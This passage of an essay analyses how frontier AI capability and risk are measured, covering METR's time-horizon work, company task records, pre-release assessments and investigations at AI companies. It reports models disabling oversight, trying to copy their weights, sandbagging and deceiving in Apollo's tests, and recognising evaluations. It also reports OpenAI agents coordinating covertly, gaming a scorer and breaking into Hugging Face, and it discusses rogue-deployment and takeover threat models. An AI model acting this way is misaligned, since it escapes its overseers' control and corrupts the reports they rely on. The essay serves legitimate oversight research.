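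In a pilot published at the end of November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR tried to avoid both this problem and the refusal to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

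Nobody in these trials has to give up AI, so developers have less reason to decline to take part. If each new trial includes the model from the last one, the results can also form a chain, much as shared models link two tests in Epoch AI's index. The chain would measure progress from one model to the next, but not how people with AI compare with people without it.

The 1.8 also depends on how quickly gains on the task slow. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 50% after four hours and by only 52% after eight. A new model that gets people to 52% in four hours then counts as a speed-up of two, although the four-hour result is only slightly better. On a task where people keep making steady gains, the same advantage would give a much smaller number. METR published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its full posts, and one optimisation task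 can't represent research in general.

### Work that passes the tests

People can also check automated scores by reading the work. METR did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged the work as a whole and found none of it ready to use as it stood. Fixing the code that passed would have taken a person an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer took to do the whole task. The usual faults were missing tests, thin documentation and untidy code.

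This may help explain the slowdown in the developer trial, which used models of the same generation. A developer who accepts code that is two-thirds finished still has to read, understand and fix it.

METR repeated the exercise on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, attributes the rejections to code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions. The maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and METR's estimate adjusts for this. The models couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally would, so some of the rejected work might have needed only one more round of revision.

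Counting reviewers' rejections could greatly shorten a model's time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, a model that passed every automatic test would succeed only 50% of the time. Its 50% horizon could not extend to tasks on which it sometimes failed the tests. Real rejection rates are probably lower for very short tasks, where there is less to get wrong. But an employer clearly can't use a horizon based on automatic scoring to predict how much usable work to expect.

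### Company records and Naam's ratios

In 2026 AI companies began to publish records of how agents perform on their own staff's work. The records are first-party evidence that no outsider has verified, but they cover jobs that researchers needed done, with the ambiguity and broken tools that benchmark designers remove.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that the famous capability charts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimated current models' 80% horizons, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, using the rule of thumb that links Epoch AI's index to METR's time horizon. He then compared these with the 80% horizons of agents working inside two companies, which he put at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. The index-derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

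Multiplying back gives horizons of about nine hours and six hours. METR has not measured either, and both depend on the rule of thumb continuing to hold. The gap does not depend much on the rule, because METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about four hours, is already 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

OpenAI's document supports the general size of Naam's figure. OpenAI reports success rates for two lengths of task in March and October 2026. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint and fitting METR's curve through the two points gives rough horizons for both months:

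| | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck. He raised his figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, while the October estimate has no such adjustment and extrapolates far below the shortest task in the table. Google's record is harder to check. It covers a single period, so it can't show a trend, and Naam estimated the nine minutes from one chart.

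It is more doubtful whether the ratios compare like with like. Naam acknowledges that a specialist could sometimes finish METR's tasks in a tenth of the time its contractors need. If the companies' estimates assume such a specialist, a tenfold difference in human times could explain most of the gap, leaving factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, those factors would equal six or seven months of progress.

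The human times in OpenAI's record are also estimates, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task in its September data had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended work, so the record may favour checkable tasks, much as benchmarks do. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, whereas a benchmark would not count a run as the model's success if a person had helped.

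Some faults in the record make the agents look less capable than they are. Suppose one request in ten is impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to score 80% overall. With the slope of the October curve, this alone would make the measured 80% horizon almost three times too short. A benchmark designer would repair or remove such tasks, but an employer has to deal with them as part of normal work. Naam's figure can therefore describe working life fairly even if it is a poor measure of a model's ability.

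Naam's argument about growth is potentially more important. He notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take just over two years at METR's latest rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, similarly argued that even if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to very capable agents in under a decade. This defence works only if performance on real tasks grows about as fast as performance on benchmarks, and Naam says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

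The answer seems to depend on the success rate. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, which would be very slow. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's rate. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This could happen because some requests are impossible and some tools are broken, which a better model does not fix, but it could also happen if agents are still careless.

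The tasks may have changed as well. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If they hand over harder jobs as soon as agents can manage the old ones, the success rate will understate progress. METR's fixed suite avoids that problem but is less realistic. A company could test whether harder tasks are hiding progress by giving new agents a sample of the previous year's requests.

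### Levels, trends and impressions

The benchmarks, the company records and METR's fixed-task pilot all show newer models accomplishing more than older ones. They differ mainly in the level of ability they show. An agent that can do a benchmark task of several hours may fail at much shorter jobs in a real organisation. Nobody has yet measured how much harder tasks, stricter judges and different ways of estimating human time each contribute to that gap.

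The highest estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from people's own impressions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was studying AI research at the company, considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. The 2025 developer trial gives another reason for caution. OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete, though hypothetical, question about what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, which suggests that they find the tools valuable.

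The records also complicate a common explanation for the gap, that agents do best at work with a clear check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics, and warns that it may be less general than it looks. At OpenAI, however, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

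Communication tasks may be easier than infrastructure tasks, or a classifier may be more likely to rate a plausible memo as a success than a program that crashes. Researchers who know the work could find out by rereading a sample of both kinds, as the maintainers did with SWE-bench. Until someone does, a company's average success rate could rise just because its staff ask agents to write more memos.

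## Assessments of single models before release

A company about to release a model needs evidence about that model and may ask outside evaluators for some. The two sides agree on terms, and the evaluator gets a checkpoint and time to test it. The company usually reviews the findings before publication and summarises them in the system card. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

METR's assessment of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, set the pattern for its later work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new steps. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about matters METR could not test. That November, METR repeated both steps for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor built for programming, and published a dated log of the work.

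### Two weeks in November

| Date (2025) | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 4 November | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | OpenAI adds access to the model's reasoning, and METR sends its questions |
| 7 November | OpenAI provides a second checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is final |
| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected it and advises METR to rerun its tests |
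| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR's published results come from tests it ran after the warning about the bug, except where it mentions the early checkpoint. It therefore had about three days with the version used for those results before it sent OpenAI a draft.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. They checked only for confidential material, under an informal understanding, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

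Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, to keep their hidden tests intact. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning but did not promise to delete what METR sent. That may be why METR read the reasoning in only 81 runs, none of them from HCAST, the largest part of its task suite.

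### From a time horizon to a judgement of risk

METR considered two developments that it thinks could lead to an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run without people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR did not assess misuse, persuasion or whether the model's aims matched its developer's.

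A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little checking. METR expects that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. If the figure were 15%, the work would be at most 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15), even if the code appeared instantly. Rogue replication would require agents to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them. METR judged that a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would still be too short for either.

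It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the same suite. Counting 14 runs with cheating as successes and dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised the new figure to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below 20 hours.

METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become in the next six months. It drew many plausible growth rates and starting points from its data, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because this was also below 20 hours, METR concluded that the risk of a takeover by OpenAI's agents over that period was very low, provided the trend held.

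Only one of these numbers, the 2 hours 42 minutes, is a measurement. METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, so it could hardly have observed a model reaching that level. It also had no direct evidence of the time horizon that rogue replication would require. Its main reason for confidence was that agents do worse in messy settings than on its tasks. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

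The forecast also left little margin. METR's corrected time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, close to the worst case METR had forecast for OpenAI in April. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the newer version of METR's suite gives recent models longer horizons. Still, a conclusion that covers only six months is of little use unless someone repeats the assessment in time.

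### What OpenAI had to vouch for

Parts of METR's argument depend on facts that only OpenAI could know. METR did not verify OpenAI's answers and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

| OpenAI's assurance | Consequence if it is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | The measured horizon may be too short |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of honest effort |
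| It had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI may be able to run a more capable system than METR tested |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Internal tests may already show greater ability |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model may have chances for sabotage that METR left out |

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information that supported the 20-hour limit, which readers have no way to check.

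A company has good reason not to lie in written answers that could later become public, but it can be mistaken. For example, OpenAI called a checkpoint final on 11 November and reported a possible bug in it the next day. A company can also be honestly mistaken about what its training rewarded.

Evaluators need fewer assurances from a developer to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. SecureBio's April 2026 finding that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on biological knowledge would be valid even if OpenAI had answered no questions about the model's training. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have held back or the testers might have failed to elicit its full knowledge.

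### What reaches the system card

A developer's summary of an external evaluation can be very short. The section on external cyber evaluations in OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 takes up less than a page, according to the card's table of contents.

A card may also cover a product that nobody tested in full. OpenAI (2026) mostly relies on GPT-5.5's safety results to judge GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra parallel computing. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could materially change the risk. This is a reasonable way to save work, but METR's and AISI's results show that a model can sometimes do much more with a larger computing budget. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI to recognize when GPT-5.5's results don't apply to Pro.

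Readers may not be able to tell which version of a model a result belongs to. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's system card calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers can choose dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect the two sets of names, so an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the model has changed.

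### Tests for deception

Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier companies on tests before release. In its tests for scheming, a model typically has a goal, some tools and an opportunity to achieve the goal by deceiving people. Apollo examines what the model does and, where it has access, the model's reasoning. In its tests from late 2024, models including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disabled oversight, tried to copy their own weights, underperformed on purpose and kept up a deception through repeated questioning. These results showed that the models could deceive when the situation encouraged it, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

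Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the system cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, among others, report that the models speculated about being tested.

A model's recognition that it is being evaluated can change the result of the evaluation. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 while the model was working. When Apollo removed passages about being evaluated, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

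Models' suspicion that they are being tested can distort comparisons between generations. Suppose two models each act covertly in 25% of runs when they take the situation as real and in 10% when they suspect a test. The older model suspects a test in 10% of runs, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10%, or 23.5%. The newer model suspects a test in 60% of runs, so its rate is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%, or 16%. A chart of the two scores would show covert behaviour falling by almost a third, although both models would behave identically in real use.

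To correct for this, an evaluator would need to know how often each model recognised the test, and a model's written reasoning is a poor guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but detected unspoken recognition in 6.5% by examining the model's internal states. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has also described a steep rise in evaluation awareness. The summary of Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. An experimental model may not be typical of released ones, so these two points don't establish a growth rate.

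Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, can distort tests of ability. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise a METR task fairly easily. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning it read, and its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial. This is some evidence that the model was trying, but a model that hid its intentions well would also have left few signs.

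### Access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can state more exactly what a test involved. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What the evaluator can conclude |
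| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Outputs and reasoning, checkpoints, versions without trained-in refusals, option to switch filters off | System prompt (standing instructions), outline of training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of each output token, filter responses | Methods behind internal tests, settings used in the product | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and of how safeguards withstand attack |
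| AL3 | Internal states, control over how further training works, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, detailed training data, safety datasets | Whether there are hidden abilities or signs of deception, and whether the company's own claims hold up |

At AL1, an evaluator has to ask a question repeatedly to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. If the true rate is 3%, a hundred attempts give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half the rate. At AL2, the evaluator can use token probabilities to calculate the chance of a given short answer directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that refusals or weak prompting concealed.

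Examining a model's internals with AL3 access is the most promising way to address models recognizing tests, because it works even if that recognition doesn't appear in the model's output. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried AL3 access on a closed model. They think companies could already offer AL2 access safely.

### The time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues' lowest level, AL1, includes at least 20 working days of testing, a figure they take from the EU's code of practice. Apollo and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers nine weekdays, so even this relatively well-documented assessment fell short of AL1. Since METR's suite alone takes at least a week, such a short window leaves little time for a new test or a second attempt.

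Conditions did not obviously improve in 2026. Some testers told Axios in July that companies were giving them days where they had once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several evaluators often had to share one connection with a usage cap. The reports are anonymous and give no average, but they are consistent with the cases that have known dates.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber benchmark built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

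Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, argues that outside assessments should complement internal testing, not replace it. Internal teams know their own systems best, and few outsiders combine skill in testing AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. The Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it.

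It also argues that different purposes need different access. An assessor who checks a company's reasoning may need documents but no access to the model, while one who applies new methods needs more time with the model. Full replication takes a lot of computing and staff time, and may expose methods the company wants to keep secret.

The security concern is reasonable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Google supported the report, which was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but also accept that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture and that leaked knowledge of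 its filters could help attackers.

These arguments justify secure rooms, controlled connections and careful vetting. They are much weaker as reasons for a one-week test or a shared usage cap, since two more weeks with the same access would reveal few additional secrets. The better argument for short tests is that longer ones take up staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer describe the released version.

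### Whether testing before release comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. OpenAI later traced the activity to a research model it had not intended to release. An assessment tied to a public release would not have covered that model. Apollo Research argued in September that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident, and that point is hard to dispute.

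METR's design deals with part of the problem because its forecast covers future models and allows for more capable ones already in internal use. The forecast can show that a company may soon have a dangerous model, but it can't show what a particular internal model is doing.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) raises a further objection that applies even to models the public will get. A scheming model could pass a final test, though only if it chose well when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. The same tendency might have been easier to see earlier in training.

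The company's own repairs could hide misaligned reasoning. If staff notice alarming reasoning, they might add examples of better reasoning to the training data. Each repair may be sensible, but after many rounds the effect can be hard to distinguish from training the model to conceal what it thinks. OpenAI's assurance to METR covered only direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, so it could be true without ruling out this process.

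Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review the record of what staff noticed and changed. Companies could begin by running an evaluator's tests themselves and sending it the transcripts. Much of this could happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a competent schemer emerge in practice, so nobody can show that testing during training would catch one. During training, models also reason about how graders will score them, so testing earlier doesn't avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

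Evaluators still need to test the final checkpoint for misuse risks, because customers get that version with its actual safeguards. UK AISI proposed in its early work to test models throughout their lives, for instance when a model beats the previous best during training or gains new tools after release.

### Reading the reports as a series

METR has published assessments of individual models since March 2023. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each as a partnership with the company or as work done without the company's involvement. Of the eight reports from August 2024 to early April 2025, only the two on DeepSeek models were done without company involvement. Evaluators can assess a closed model before release only if its developer agrees, so gaps in the pre-release record aren't random.

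Results from the same tests are the most comparable. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted the same suite, and both failed every attempt at two larger programming projects that METR scored by hand. Together, these results are good evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only modestly better than GPT-5 at those kinds of work.

The conclusions are harder to compare. METR found low risk in both its GPT-5 report and its November report, but the two differed in scope. The GPT-5 report considered further development no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. The November report instead considered six months of development, because defining future progress by the resulting improvement risked being circular. It also dropped a broad assessment of whether a model might sabotage work inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that results from different assessors are difficult to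 compare without technical standards.

Repeated findings of low risk do not strengthen the evidence as much as independent tests would. If five reports all assume that a company did not train its models to hide their reasoning, one false assurance from the company could undermine all five. Dated predictions are more useful because later measurements can show whether they were right. METR's forecast for April 2026 is one of the few in these reports that outsiders can check this way.

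## Investigations inside AI companies

An assessment tied to a release misses the models that a company keeps for internal use and gives little information about how staff use and supervise AI. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. That November, it announced that it would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole and combine the assessments into public reports on the industry.

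### Four companies in one report

METR published the first of these, a pilot, in May 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

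METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). A task suite can establish only means, so for motive and opportunity METR drew on the companies' answers, system cards and a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder.

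METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. The finding describes one month, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The publication terms were new. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved its non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing unwelcome findings,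 readers would not know, and the industry would look safer than it was.

METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a weakness existed at one company or at all four.

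The better terms did not apply to METR's other work. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to review and approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had nevertheless supplied updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire for that evaluation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, but was under contract to METR. They published their report on 26 August.

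In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents that coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. Each agent was supposed to be working in its own isolated environment, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his summary that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

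The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the scorer worked. According to early accounts, the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. A company that believed those accounts might just guard its answer keys better, which would not remove the reason for the attack.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds for each, so the investigators can't have read everything closely. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July, so the report covers little of what led up to the attack. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. That statement gives readers some assurance, but they still have to take the investigators' word for what was important.

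In late July METR had proposed a more thorough process. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would try to establish what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced them. Explaining how the motives arose takes training records and probably new experiments, and six days is very little time for that. METR and Redwood also needed an invitation, whereas the American agency that investigates air crashes can demand evidence from an airline. By early October METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

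### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest investigation concerned a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research until safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic had addressed this risk in its February 2026 risk report, partly with a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

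From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

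According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the data it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents. METR also saw internal surveys and analyses, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic also withheld data because it was too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR considered them among the best-informed people at the company on this question. Their help probably improved the study, but it also made METR more dependent on the company's own understanding of its data.

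METR's main measurement compares two rates of progress on Anthropic's adapted version of Epoch AI's index. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after it. The rate has then risen 1.9-fold, and the latest year contains almost two years of progress at the old rate. METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, but the result varied with the models and methods it used:

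| Basis of the estimate | Current rate relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The overall judgement is wider than the statistical interval because METR also had to allow for faults in the index. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the earlier period, which would make an ordinary later rate look like an acceleration.

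METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers, and the table can't show which is right. The first is that Anthropic's earlier results were understated. In the invented example, if every score up to October 2025 was 5 points too low, the old rate would still be 10 points a year, but the real gain in the following year would be 14 points instead of 19, so the rate would have risen 1.4-fold. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the figure for all developers the more misleading one.

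### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the growth of compute had not sped up. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in October 2026 without AI, so the 80% is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal data.

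In the informal polls described earlier, staff reported a 12-fold gain, about double what they had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Individual gains of this size can be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. The unchanged work, such as waiting for a training run, would then take up most of the time.

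METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

According to Mowshowitz, the result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR chose its methods to reach a dramatic number, though it doesn't make the number more precise.

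### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger safeguards, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR had read, that was less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

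METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made a borderline result look like a clear negative.

After the November study, Cotra wrote that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. But METR's factor of two covers all causes of faster progress. On METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1), slightly short of a doubling. METR's plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Anthropic would do better to plan its safeguards for the possibility that it has crossed the threshold than to wait for a more exact estimate.

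### What Anthropic removed, and what readers can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

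Anthropic said it withheld the confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give rivals a roadmap, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. This is a good argument for hiding a training method, but readers can't judge how much of the missing evidence was of that kind.

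Outsiders can check that METR's argument is consistent, compare its result with Anthropic's earlier statements, and look up the scores of released models. But released models alone don't show the acceleration clearly. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at those could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise a steady rate. The rest of the evidence comes from internal models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders could test these if Anthropic released them, but Anthropic would also have to say which model was which, because METR's report uses codenames that differ even from the company's internal ones.

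Readers cannot check the interviews, the compute data or the 80% figure. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to read it. Full publication would let other people examine the evidence, but it might not settle the question.

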